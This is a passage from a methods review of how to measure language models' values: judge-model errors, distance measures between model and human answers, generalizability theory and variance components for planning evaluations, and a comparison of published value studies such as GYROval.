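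Using several judges reduces the errors peculiar to any one of them. For a single label, Camuffo and colleagues recommend two models, three to five wordings of the instructions and 20 repetitions of each. Researchers should also report the result under each judge alone, as Timoneda did. He excluded the 6.1% of answers on which the judges' labels differed, which is simple but creates new missing data. The share was 11.4% for answers on climate change, so the exclusions were uneven across topics.

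Using judges from different companies does not remove the errors they share. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) had Claude write survey answers and then compared ratings of them by Claude and GPT-4o. The two models' errors varied by almost the same amount, about a quarter as much as the errors of a method that uses text embeddings (numerical representations of a passage's meaning) to compare each answer with sample answers. Vera Pichardo interprets the small variation as a general property of language models and not a sign of Claude favouring its own text. But the language models also matched the intended rating much more often (83% to 87% of cases, compared with 65% to 67% for the embedding method), and more accurate raters should have less varied errors. An independent method is useful mainly as a warning when its results point in a different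 direction from the language models' ratings.

### From coded answers to one score

When some answers are missing, an average can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose a researcher asks a model two items ten times each. The model answers the first item every time and favours equality in nine replies. It answers the second only twice and rejects equality both times. Averaging the two items' percentages gives (90% + 0%)/2 = 45%, while pooling the 12 usable replies gives 9/12, or 75%. Pooling gives less weight to the items a model avoids. Didenko and colleagues averaged by item and tested pooling among 48 versions of their analysis, which also varied how they treated refusals.

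Evaluations that compare models with people need a measure of distance. Mean-squared difference (MSD) uses only the average answers. The researcher converts each answer scale to run from 0 to 1, subtracts the human average from the model's average for each question, squares the result and averages over questions. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full distributions:

KL = Σ *p*(a) × ln(*p*(a)/*q*(a))

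where *p*(a) is the share of the model's replies that give answer *a* and *q*(a) is the share of people who do. It is 0 if the distributions are identical. Exchanging *p* and *q* changes the result. The 1-Wasserstein distance, which OpinionQA uses, also takes account of how far apart the answers are on the scale.

All of these measures treat each question separately. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) adds self-correlation distance, which compares how answers to different questions are related. The researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, once across people and once across runs of the model, then takes the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two correlation tables (the square root of the sum of the squared differences).

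Two hypothetical sets of model answers show how these measures can give conflicting results. In this example, people answer two questions about equality on a scale from 1 to 5 and are polarised on both: 40% choose 1, 5% choose 2, 10% choose 3, 5% choose 4 and 40% choose 5. Their answers to the two questions correlate at 0.3. In set X, the model answers 3 in 80% of runs, 2 in 10% and 4 in 10%, and the correlation is also 0.3. In set Y, the shares from 1 to 5 are 30%, 5%, 10%, 5% and 50%, and the correlation is 0.9.

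| Measure | Set X | Set Y | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-squared difference | 0 | 0.01 | X |
| KL divergence | 1.80 | 0.03 | Y |
| 1-Wasserstein distance (0 to 1) | 0.375 | 0.10 | Y |
| Self-correlation distance | 0 | 0.85 | X |

Set X has exactly the right average, but most of its answers are ones that few people give. Set Y reproduces the polarisation, but its answers to the two questions are much more consistent than people's. X is better for studying average opinion, and Y is better for studying how divided people are.

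Libovický tested how the method of questioning affects such measures. He gave 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared their answers with those of people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Czechia, Iran and China. The models either gave a number directly or reasoned step by step first. He used both greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The table gives the MSD between the models' answers in English and Americans' answers.

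| Model | Direct, greedy | Direct, sampled | Step by step, greedy | Step by step, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the MSD between Americans and Britons was 0.009, and the largest MSD between any two of the six countries was 0.069, between Germany and Iran. With step-by-step reasoning and sampling, Mistral was about as close to Americans as one Western country is to another. With greedy decoding, its distance from Americans on the same questions was more than twice the distance between Germany and Iran.

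Greedy decoding gave a larger distance than sampling for all four models in both prompt types, partly for an arithmetic reason. Suppose people average 0.5 on a question and a model answers 1 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest. The model's sampled average is 0.6, so the squared difference is 0.01. If 1 is the most probable answer, greedy decoding records it every time, and the squared difference becomes 0.25. Step-by-step reasoning had less consistent effects. With sampling, it brought three models closer to Americans but moved EuroLLM further away.

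The correlation between MSD and KL divergence across all settings, languages and countries was 0.465. It ranged from 0.276 for LLaMA 3 to 0.832 for Mistral, so researchers cannot assume that the two measures are interchangeable. Libovický calls the relation weak, but the correlation between the rankings was higher, at 0.717, which suggests that the measures agree more often on which setting is closer than on how much closer it is.

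Even in the setting with the lowest MSD, Mistral's self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between the human populations. Its answers to different questions were too strongly related. Libovický treats each run as comparable to one respondent. That assumption affects this result more than the others, partly because the model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation and could match its earlier answers. The measure is most useful for silicon sampling, where researchers need realistic relations between answers.

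Distance measures also need many runs. Libovický found that MSD became stable after about 100 samples and KL divergence after several hundred, but most of the earlier studies he reviewed had used one to ten. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to match the measure to the purpose. It used models to fill in more than 5 million missing survey answers and found that total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions) was a poor guide to the quality of the completed data.

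## Estimating the size of each error from a pilot study

A researcher who tests how much a model values equality has to choose items, wordings and judges, and another researcher could reasonably choose different ones. A pilot study estimates how much the score depends on each choice before the researcher spends most of the budget. The pilot should be crossed, meaning the model answers every item under every prompt variant several times and every judge codes every reply. With 30 items, five prompt variants and three repeats, the model writes 450 replies, and three judges produce 1,350 codes.

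If each judge coded different replies instead, the researcher could not tell whether a judge was strict or the replies really did reject equality.

### Splitting a score into parts

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a single judge scores each reply from 0 (rejects equality) to 1 (favours it). An additive equation writes every score as a sum:

score = overall average + item effect + prompt effect + item-by-prompt interaction + residual

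Suppose the overall average is 0.60. An item about school places scores 0.20 above it, and one wording scores 0.05 below it, so the two together should give 0.75. If the model averages 0.85 on that item with that wording, the interaction is +0.10. The wording lowers scores in general but raises them for school places. One of the replies to this combination scores 0.80, which leaves a residual of −0.05.

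With several judges, the equation also includes a judge effect and interactions between the judges and the other factors. A judge effect means one judge gives higher scores overall. An item-by-judge interaction means the judges disagree about particular replies, which can happen even when their average scores are identical.

A variance component is the variance of one of these effects. Researchers cannot take it directly from the averages, because the item averages would differ slightly by chance even if all the items were equivalent. They therefore calculate a mean square for each source and subtract the part that comes from other sources. For items, the mean square is the variance of the 30 item averages multiplied by 15, the number of replies per item. The table shows invented results for the pilot of 450 replies.

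| Source | Mean square | What it contains | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.74 | residual + 3 × interaction + 15 × items | (0.74 − 0.14)/15 = 0.04 |
| Prompts | 0.50 | residual + 3 × interaction + 90 × prompts | (0.50 − 0.14)/90 = 0.004 |
| Item-by-prompt | 0.14 | residual + 3 × interaction | (0.14 − 0.05)/3 = 0.03 |
| Residual | 0.05 | residual | 0.05 |

Each multiplier is the number of answers in the corresponding average: 3 per combination, 15 per item and 90 per prompt. When some combinations are missing, software for mixed models estimates the same quantities.

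### Random and fixed factors

The method comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in a 1972 book. Classical test theory combines all the error in a score into one term, while generalizability theory separates the error by source and estimates how well the score from one version of a test represents the average over all the versions the researcher would have accepted. The crossed pilot is called a generalizability study. A decision study, or D-study, then uses the variance components from the pilot to predict the precision of other designs.

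The researcher first has to decide which factors are random and which are fixed. Items, prompt variants and repeats are usually random, because the researcher could equally well have used others, and their effects on the average shrink as more of them are included. A factor is fixed if the conclusion is only about the levels tested, which is usually the case for the language model under evaluation.

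Messing argues for treating temperature as fixed, rather than treating the tested settings as random draws, because text generated at temperature 0 differs in kind from text generated at 1, and results at the tested settings may not predict results at others. He cites an experiment on nine models in which accuracy hardly changed up to a temperature of 1.0 but fell above that.

Judges are harder to classify as fixed or random. Messing calls them fixed because researchers choose a few specific products, but in his totals he divides the differences between judges by the number of judges, as one would for a random factor. This makes sense if another researcher might have used other judges, as is nearly always true in a value evaluation. Camuffo and colleagues base their protocol for coding text on the same theory and treat multiple models, prompts and repeated samples as the counterparts of multiple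 human coders.

### Dividing 2,000 calls

Once the components are known, a D-study needs only one formula. For *N* items, *V* prompts and *R* repeats of each combination,

variance of the average score = items/*N* + prompts/*V* + item-by-prompt/(*N* × *V*) + residual/(*N* × *V* × *R*)

Each component is divided by the number of independent draws of that effect. Suppose the researcher can afford 2,000 calls and plans to ask 200 items ten times each with one prompt. Using the components from the pilot, the variance is

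0.04/200 + 0.004/1 + 0.03/200 + 0.05/2,000 = 0.004375

and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.066. The single prompt accounts for 91% of this variance, even though prompts had the smallest component in the pilot, because nothing averages it out.

The usual formula, which uses only the spread of the item averages, gives 0.019 here. It misses the effect of the wording, because one wording shifts all 200 items by the same amount and does not change the differences between them. The resulting 95% interval would contain the average over all suitable prompts only about 43% of the time.

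| Items | Prompts | Repeats | Standard error | Usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 0.066 | 0.019 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.008 |
| 200 | 5 | 2 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.015 |

Every row uses 2,000 calls. Replacing the ten repeats with ten prompts cuts the standard error by more than 60%. Replacing the repeats with 1,800 extra items barely reduces the error, and it makes the usual interval so narrow that it would contain the target only 19% of the time.

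When each combination is asked once, the standard error is smallest if the ratio of items to prompts equals the ratio of their components, here 10 to 1. About 141 items with 14 prompts would give a standard error of 0.0247, compared with 0.0253 for the design with 200 items. The gain is trivial, so a researcher who already has 200 good items should keep them all.

Comparing two models requires a different calculation. If both answer the same items under the same prompts, any effect they share cancels, as a shared bias does. Suppose that 0.003 of the prompt component is common to both models and 0.001 is specific to each. With one prompt, the specific parts give the difference between the models a standard error of √(2 × 0.001), or 0.045. If each model had received a different randomly chosen prompt, the standard error from prompt effects would be √(2 × 0.004), or 0.089. Messing therefore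 recommends one formula for deciding whether a model passes a threshold and another for ranking models.

The formula also assumes that the items represent a larger set. The US standards agency NIST examines this assumption in AI 800-3 (2026), which distinguishes two estimands. According to the news site Executive Gov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. NIST shows that their uncertainty must be estimated with different methods. In tests with 22 language models and three benchmarks, NIST found that mixed models measured generalized accuracy correctly and quantified its uncertainty more efficiently than simpler averaging.

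Questions about values have no correct answers, but the distinction still applies to the share of egalitarian answers. If the 200 items are the whole target, the item term drops out, and the standard error with ten prompts falls only from 0.025 to 0.021. For a 30-item questionnaire with ten prompts and one repeat, the standard error falls from 0.045 to 0.026. The smaller figure supports conclusions about that questionnaire, but not about equality in other situations.

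### Total Evaluation Error in practice

Messing combined variance components with D-studies under the name Total Evaluation Error and applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects; and Chatbot Arena, which records which of two chatbot replies people prefer. None of these is a benchmark of models' values, but an appendix covers the coding of political text, which is closer to a value evaluation.

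The table gives the largest source of variance in the final average for four of these tests. It also shows how often a 95% interval from one arbitrary combination of prompt, temperature and judge contained the average over the full design. For MMLU, which has no judge, the combinations vary the model taking the exam, and each model's intervals are compared with that model's own average.

| Test | Largest source | Prompt effect | Coverage, usual interval | Coverage, corrected interval |
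|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Judges, 43.8% | under 0.5% | 80% | 93% |
| MMLU | Items, 35.0% | 14.7% | 93% | 93% |
| Political text, rated 1 to 5 | Judges, 54.4% | 8.1% | 42% | 89% |
| Political text, compared in pairs | Judges, 68.4% | 0.4% | 27% | 56% |

For AILuminate, three LLM judges decided whether replies to hazardous requests were safe. They rated about 94% of the replies safe, so most of the variation came from a few borderline cases and from how strict each judge was. Differences in overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variation, and disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%.

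The tiny prompt effect measures only how the wording of the instructions affected the judges. The replies were already written, so the test did not measure how the wording of a question changes a model's answer. The main effect also understates how much wording mattered to the judges. The interaction between prompts and judges contributed another 12.4%, because a wording that makes one judge stricter may make another more lenient.

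Messing projects that using one judge instead of three would increase the variance by 106%. That figure appears to leave out differences in the judges' overall strictness. If all three judge-related shares of the variance tripled, the increase would be about 146%.

MMLU needs no judges because a computer compares the chosen letter with an answer key. Three models answered 200 questions under five prompts, and the questions were the largest source of variance. Differences between the models contributed 25.0% of the variance, and the interaction between prompts and models contributed 13.8%. Messing also tested whether the variance components could help improve a study's design. With a large budget, using all 200 questions and then adding prompts gave about half the error of asking each question three times under one prompt.

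The way a program handles incomplete replies can distort a result like this one. Suppose a model would get half the questions right under each of five prompts, but one prompt encourages it to explain its answer first. If 30% of the replies to that prompt hit the length limit before giving a letter and the program scores them as wrong, accuracy under that prompt falls from 50% to 35%. This drop alone would add 0.0045 to the prompt component, several times the 0.001 that Messing reports. A researcher would then mistake a processing error for an effect of wording, and might add more prompt variants when a higher length limit would solve the problem.

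The usual confidence interval can become less reliable as the sample grows. Messing had three judges each rate the replies in 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches under five prompts, then repeatedly drew smaller samples and calculated intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 100 matches, about 95% of the intervals contained the average of the full set. With 2,000 matches, only 79% did, because the intervals were narrower but still centred on one judge's ratings under one prompt. Intervals that accounted for the variation between judges and prompts contained the average at least 95% of the time.

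Averaging over judges and prompts also raised agreement with human voters from 67.0% to 74.9% in matches where both the voters and the judges picked a winner. However, the averaged ratings picked a winner less often, and when ties are counted too, agreement rose only from 40.5% to 41.6%. Averaging therefore seems to have helped partly by leaving the difficult matches undecided.

When prompt effects go unmeasured, researchers can also benefit from selective reporting. In the invented equality test, a researcher who tried ten prompts on the same 200 items and published only the highest score would inflate the result by about 0.10 through chance. Messing cites a similar practice on Chatbot Arena, where Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 before its launch and published only the best result.

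### Coding political text

For the appendix, four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, wrote replies to prompts on five dimensions of political ideology. Three LLM judges then rated 150 replies from 1 to 5 and, in a separate run, compared 150 pairs of replies. Each judge ran three times with every combination of five judging prompts and three temperatures.

In both formats, the choice of judge accounted for more than half of the variance. With ratings, the usual 95% interval missed the full-design average for 58% of the possible combinations, while the corrected interval missed it for 11%. A researcher who had one judge code the ideology of these replies and reported the usual interval would therefore have missed the full-design average more often than not.

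Correction worked much less well for paired comparisons, where even the wider interval covered the average only 56% of the time. This is probably because judges often had to choose between two equally liberal replies, and so chose more or less arbitrarily. When Messing gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same pairs and allowed ties, it declared a tie in 84.7% of them. In the forced choices, the order of the replies alone accounted for 20.9% of the variance. Allowing ties or using ratings would address the arbitrary choices more directly than widening the interval.

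A different appendix test compares LLM judges with people. Nine people decided which country each of 50 replies favoured, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. Single combinations of prompt, judge and temperature were right 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80.2%, a gain of about two replies out of 50. Roughly a quarter of the single combinations did at least as well, but a researcher would not have known in advance which ones.

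The variation between combinations was more useful for finding mistakes. Messing divided the replies into three groups according to how much their codes changed. Accuracy was 100% in the most stable group, 78.6% in the middle one and 54.6% in the least stable. A researcher who can pay for a few hours of human coding should therefore use some of that time to check the replies whose codes change most, but still needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

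### Why the shares change

A variance share depends on the study's design, so none of these percentages carries over to another test, partly because the shares change with the number of questions and prompts. The component for MMLU questions is about 0.06, far larger than the 0.001 for prompts, but the study divides the first by 200 questions and the second by five prompts. With 50 prompts and the same 200 questions, prompts would account for little of the variance.

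The choice of judges also matters. Messing had three panels code the same 24 AILuminate replies. Differences in strictness between judges contributed 1.3% of the variance in a panel of mixed ability, 3.7% in a panel of open-weight models, and 40.6% in a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The more capable judges disagreed more, at least on this small set, so using a better judge doesn't remove the need for several.

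Each source's share also depends on the scale of measurement. A rise from 94% to 97% safe is three points, but it roughly doubles the odds. When Messing repeated the analysis on the logarithm of the odds, the judges' share for AILuminate increased from 43.8% to 70.7%. On MMLU, the prompts' share rose from 14.7% to 35.7%, overtaking the questions' share, which fell to 23.4%. He describes the ranking of the sources as stable, and the ranks correlate at 0.95 for MMLU, but the largest source on that test changed. Researchers who plan to report a percentage of egalitarian answers should use the components on the percentage scale, and should repeat the analysis on the log-odds scale if nearly all the answers agree.

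A pilot measures prompt variance only across the variants it tests. Messing warns that paraphrases written by a language model may resemble each other more than those written by independent researchers would. Estimates based on such paraphrases are therefore lower bounds. For value questions, changing the option order and layout has affected answers more than paraphrasing has, so a pilot with five paraphrases in one layout could miss most of the prompt variance.

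If the equation omits an effect, the analysis may also attribute the resulting variance to another source. In Messing's first run of the paired comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second reply 91% of the time, and the analysis attributed 20.7% of the variance to differences between judges. After Messing recorded which reply had come second, that figure fell to 0.2%, but the analysis then attributed much of the noise to the interaction between items and judges. He eventually replaced the judges and the prompt, and tested every pair in both orders.

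### How large the pilot has to be

To find the largest source of error, Messing recommends at least 30 items, two prompts and three repeats (180 calls). For usable estimates of the components, he recommends three prompts, five repeats and at least two judges on part of the data. In his simulations, using three or more prompts kept the bias of the estimated prompt component below 4%.

Estimates with low bias are right on average over many pilots, but a single pilot can still be far off. The invented pilot had five prompts, so its prompt component is estimated from the differences between only five averages. A standard 95% interval around the estimate of 0.004 runs from about 0.0004 to 0.044. For the design with 200 items, one prompt and ten repeats, the standard error could therefore be from 0.03 to 0.21. Adding items to the pilot would not narrow this range much, but doubling the number of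 prompts would.

Messing's check is moderately encouraging. He took 30 items and three prompts from the political ratings, which reduced the number of calls from 20,250 to 2,430, and compared the results with the full run. Judges and items were the two largest sources of variance in both. But the smaller set gave no separate estimate of the prompt effect, which made up 8% of the variance in the full run. It also underestimated the variance from items relative to judges by about half, after adjusting for the number of items. Because the 30 items came from the full set, the check could not show how well a pilot predicts results for new items.

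He suggests treating projections from a pilot as accurate to within 20% to 30%. That may be optimistic for prompts. With only three prompts, his corrected 95% intervals contained the true value 80% to 90% of the time in simulations, because the intervals are calculated as if the estimated components were exact. He recommends a parametric bootstrap, which simulates many data sets from the fitted equation and uses the spread of the results to widen the interval. Researchers can also choose a design that works reasonably well across the plausible range of components. In the equality example, ten prompts with one repeat are better than one prompt with ten repeats, whatever the size of the prompt component.

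### Errors that the pilot cannot detect

An error shared by every condition leaves no variance for the pilot to measure. Suppose every judge counts a polite mention of fairness as support for equality, which raises the score by 0.08 under all ten prompts. The standard error is still 0.025, but the root mean squared error is

√(0.025² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.084

With ten times as many items and ten times as many calls, the total error would be 0.083. Halving the bias would reduce it to 0.047 without any more calls. The researcher can estimate the bias of 0.08 only with outside evidence, such as codes from trained people.

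Pilot data also do not reveal which items are missing. In Messing's example, a toxicity benchmark contains slurs and profanity but no coded hate speech, so its score measures only overt abuse, however narrow the interval. If scores barely differ between a test's categories, the categories may be too similar or the model may behave consistently, and the variance components cannot distinguish these explanations.

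Value evaluations that use free text face one more difficulty because they involve two language models, a tested model whose replies vary and a judge whose coding of those replies also varies. Messing's equation covers one of these stages at a time and leaves out interactions between them, such as a judge being lenient towards replies from its own company's models. In a comparison between companies, that leniency would look like a difference in values. To detect it, a researcher can have several judges code replies from several models and check whether the models' ranking changes with the judge.

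## Which errors are largest in published value evaluations

Few published evaluations measure their own errors, so a researcher who cannot run a pilot can rarely look up how large each error usually is. Of the fourteen instruments that Didenko and colleagues reviewed in their September 2026 article on GYROval, five used newly written items, five gave models questionnaires written for people, and four relied on existing test batteries, survey data or item banks. One of the fourteen asked each of four models 45 survey questions once, in the language of the model's developer, so a difference between two models could have come from the language or from chance.

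Only three of the fourteen came with reliability statistics. Kovač and colleagues reported how well characters kept their rank order when the conversation changed. Rozado gave 24 models eleven political tests ten times each, and the standard deviation of the repeated scores was typically 8% of their average. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, divided the noise in each item's answers by the spread between models and treated a ratio above 1 as too noisy. Restoring the original survey wording reduced their worst item's ratio from 1.45 to 0.95. However, adding a model with unusual answers lowers the ratio by widening the spread, without making any answer more reliable.

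To find out which error is largest, researchers have to vary several sources of error in one design. Five studies from 2026 do this:

- GYROval varies the model's role, the topic, the language and the temperature.
- Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had models choose between countries while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script.
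- Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown and human oversight, to models through five types of test.
- *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies the form of moral questions.
- Żatuchin (2026), in *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, measured how positively models write about companies. That is not a value, but the study is a useful test of what repeated questioning adds.

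| Study | Models | Items | Factors varied | Size of each effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didenko and colleagues | 20 (11 for language and temperature) | 224 scenarios | Role, topic, language, temperature | Agreement between model rankings (Kendall's W) of 0.69, 0.75, 0.91 and 0.96 |
| Trhlik and colleagues | 5 (1 for paraphrase and temperature) | 105 pairs of countries, compared on 6 traits | Writing task, paraphrase, temperature | Significant change in 37%, 10% and 5% of tests |
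| Hung | 8, of which 5 analysed | 15 outcomes | Type of test, repeats | Type of test: 87.6% of the variance specific to a model |
| *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* | 23 configurations | Moral judgements | Question form, repeats | 90.2% and 9.8% of the variance across forms |
| Żatuchin | 3 | 20 companies, 3 prompts each | Language, model, prompt, repeats | 32.0%, 1.7%, 0.3% and 34.8% of the variance of one answer |

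### Why these percentages cannot be ranked

Reading down the last column, one might conclude that question form (90.2%) matters slightly more than the type of test (87.6%) and far more than language (32.0%). But these are fractions of different totals. Hung's figure compares two variance components. One is 0.1963, for the part of a model's preferences that changes with the type of test, and the other is 0.0279, for the part that stays the same:

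0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%

The first component accounts for only 18.6% of the total variance in the scores, less than the 31.1% for differences between repeats. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression of the type of test.

The percentage of tests that are significant does not measure how large an error is, because even a tiny change becomes significant with enough answers. At the usual threshold, about 5% of tests are significant when nothing has changed, and Trhlik and colleagues found the same rate for temperature. Their 10% for paraphrasing is 3 tests out of 30. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce 3 or more significant results almost one time in five. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the writing task, where 22 of 60 tests on the same model were significant.

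The number and range of conditions also matter. Żatuchin's data cover eight languages, which leaves more room for differences than GYROval's two. Kendall's W also depends on the number of rankings compared. Random rankings produce an average W of 0.50 for two languages but 0.25 for four roles, so part of the gap between GYROval's W of 0.91 for language and 0.69 for role comes from comparing fewer rankings for language.

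The order of effects within each study is more informative. Temperature had the smallest effect in both studies that varied it, and in the two studies with projections for larger designs, extra repeats added least to precision. The large effects came from changing the role, the task, the type of test, the form of the question or the language. None of the five studies in the table varied the judge. But the choice of judge accounted for more than half of the variance when Messing used LLM judges to code political text, so a source of error that none of the five studies varied could have a larger effect than any they did vary.

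### Rankings that hold while scores move

GYROval's 224 crossed scenarios form two scales, one for secular choices and one for choices that favour personal freedom and equality. The model takes four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf and judging someone else's behaviour. All twenty models answered in English at temperature zero. Eleven also answered the Russian translation, and answered the English version again at the temperature their developers recommend.

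Didenko and colleagues ranked the models separately within each role, topic, language and temperature. They then calculated Kendall's W, which measures how well several rankings agree. Without ties, the formula is

W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

where *m* is the number of rankings, *n* is the number of models, and *S* is the sum of squared differences between each model's total of ranks and the average total. Suppose three models rank 1, 2, 3 as advisers and 1, 3, 2 as agents. Their totals are 2, 5 and 5, the average is 4, and *S* is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. W is therefore 72/96, or 0.75. It would be 1 if the rankings were identical. To compare factors with different numbers of rankings, it helps to convert W into the average correlation between pairs of rankings, (*m*W − 1)/(*m* − 1), which is 0.5 in this example and averages zero for random rankings.

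In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for the freedom scale and the second for the secular scale.

| Factor | Kendall's W | Average correlation between rankings | Share of the attainable correlation | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.74, 0.51 | 0.65, 0.35 | 82%, 62% | 22.4 |
| Topic | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.59, 0.41 | 86%, 95% | 20.7 |
| Language | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.79 | 90%, 79% | 2.9, 3.6 |
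| Temperature | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.97, 0.99 | 97%, 99% | No significant change |

For role and topic, the last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest average scores, with both scales combined. For language, it gives the average size of the change in a model's score between English and Russian. The attainable correlation is below 1 for role and topic because each role and each topic has its own scenarios, and even a perfectly consistent model would score somewhat differently on a different set. The researchers estimated the attainable correlation by shuffling scenarios between roles or topics. Taking it into account matters most for topics on the secular scale, where the correlation of 0.41 is low but close to the attainable 0.44.

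Every W was higher than at least 95% of the values from random rankings, which is a modest standard. The rankings were stable mostly at the top and bottom of the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second on both scales in all four roles. Models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places out of 20. T-Lite, for example, ranked 19th on the freedom scale in one role and 4th in another.

The scores themselves were much less stable. They differed by 22 points between acting as an agent and judging other people, nearly as much as the 29 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring models. A difference between one model's score as a judge and another's as an agent could therefore reflect the roles more than the models.

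The middle of the ranking moved because some models shifted more than others. On the freedom scale, DeepSeek v3.2 varied by 7 points across the four roles and GigaChat 2 Max by 46. If a company tests a model as an adviser and then uses it as an agent, the test provides reasonable evidence of how the agent will behave for DeepSeek, but perhaps very little for GigaChat.

The statistical significance of the language effect depends on the unit of analysis. Didenko and colleagues found that 11 of 22 comparisons between English and Russian remained significant after correction for multiple testing when they treated each answer as independent, but none did when they treated each scenario as one observation. Only the second analysis supports a claim about scenarios in general. Huang and colleagues also found that language had little effect on the shape of a model's value profile. For each of ten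 models, the profiles from English and Chinese questionnaires correlated at 0.95 or higher. But a correlation cannot detect a shift that raises or lowers every value equally, so this result is stronger evidence that a model's priorities are stable across languages than that its scores are.

### Three weaknesses of GYROval

The main run always presented the two options in the same order. Didenko and colleagues could identify which option counted towards the score in 141 of the 225 rows in their data file, which contains one duplicate. It was the second option in 129 of the 141 (91.5%), so a model that always chose the second option would score 91.5% on those items regardless of their content. The second option was also slightly longer on average and contained more hedging, which could lead some models to choose it for reasons unrelated to secular values or freedom.

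This flaw could also make the rankings look more stable than they are. Suppose two models would each choose the secular option 60% of the time if the order were balanced, but one picks the second option more often, which adds 10 points to its score. That model will rank higher in every role, topic and language, and W will indicate perfect agreement. An earlier pilot that varied the order found no substantial effect, but the researchers have no record of its sample size or effect sizes. They plan to rerun some of the models with the order reversed.

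GYROval also has no human baseline, so its scores can rank models but can't show whether a model is more secular than the people who use it. All the results come from a single prompt template, so the stability of the rankings is not evidence that they would hold under a different wording.

### The task and the type of test

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the task surrounding a question changes a model's answer, which most robustness checks leave out. They added one line before the question and one after it to make the choice part of a writing task, and compared four such tasks with a neutral prompt. On subjective traits, such as which country has "better vibes", the gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries changed by 1.9 places between tasks. Relative to its own average, every model favoured the Global North more with the neutral prompt and the Global South more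 in the video script task, so an evaluation that uses only a neutral prompt measures one end of the range.

A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and the model's own shutdown. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between writing tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the implied exchange rates did. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their estimated values was 2.47 times as large in one writing task as in another. Statements such as "the model prefers saving a life to receiving money" are therefore much more reliable than statements about how much money a life is worth to it.

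The 0.96 concerns the order of outcomes within one model. Trhlik and colleagues ranked models against each other. They had nine models write free text for the same five contexts and used classifiers to score the text for emotions and personality traits. The average W was 0.66, and they concluded that no ranking was independent of context. Didenko and colleagues concluded that their rankings were preserved, although their W for role was almost the same, at 0.69. Both results correspond to an average correlation of about 0.58.

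The two teams disagree mostly because one compared its result with perfect agreement and the other with chance. The spread of the scores also differs. In the free texts, the models' median difference from the baseline was 0.3 percentage points, so a trivial change could reverse the order of two models, whereas GYROval's models were up to 29 points apart. Readers can infer little from a W of about 0.7 alone about whether a change in rank matters.

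Changing the type of test had a larger effect. Hung's five tests included a forced choice between two outcomes, a direct question about exchange rates, and two "ramps", in which the model collects points until the downside attached to them becomes too great. The forced choice correlated at 0.99 with the model's prediction of its own choice, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86 with each other, but the correlations between the forced choice and the ramps were only 0.01 and −0.29. The tests that agreed had nearly the same format, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they measure a preference.

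Across the five tests, 87.6% of the model-specific variance changed with the test. In simulated data where all five tests measured the same preferences, noise in the estimates still produced an average of 27.8%. Models' views on keeping human oversight were fairly consistent across tests, but none of the differences between models on the deletion of their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) persisted when the test changed. Claude was missing from this analysis, partly because it refused 18% of the questions.

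Smaller changes to a question can also matter. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, the frame of the question accounted for 44.6% of the variance between forms, the direction of the answer scale for 19.9%, and the combination of the two for another 25.3%. The type of scale accounted for only 2% to 3%.

### What another repeat adds

Żatuchin's results seem contradictory at first. Differences between repeated answers to the same prompt were the largest source of variance in a single answer, yet more repeats hardly improved the final scores. The explanation is in how averaging divides each component. He reported precision as a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in the final averages that reflects consistent differences between the companies:

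coefficient = consistent differences / (consistent differences + error variance)

With 8 languages, 3 models, 15 prompts and one repeat, each company's average rests on 360 answers, so the variance between repeats is divided by 360. Some companies did better in some languages than in others, and that variance is divided only by 8. Using 20 repeats would increase the number of answers to 7,200 but raise the projected coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Even unlimited repeats would leave it at about 0.37. With the same variance components, 16 languages and one repeat would give about 0.52 from only 720 answers, provided the new languages resembled the old ones.

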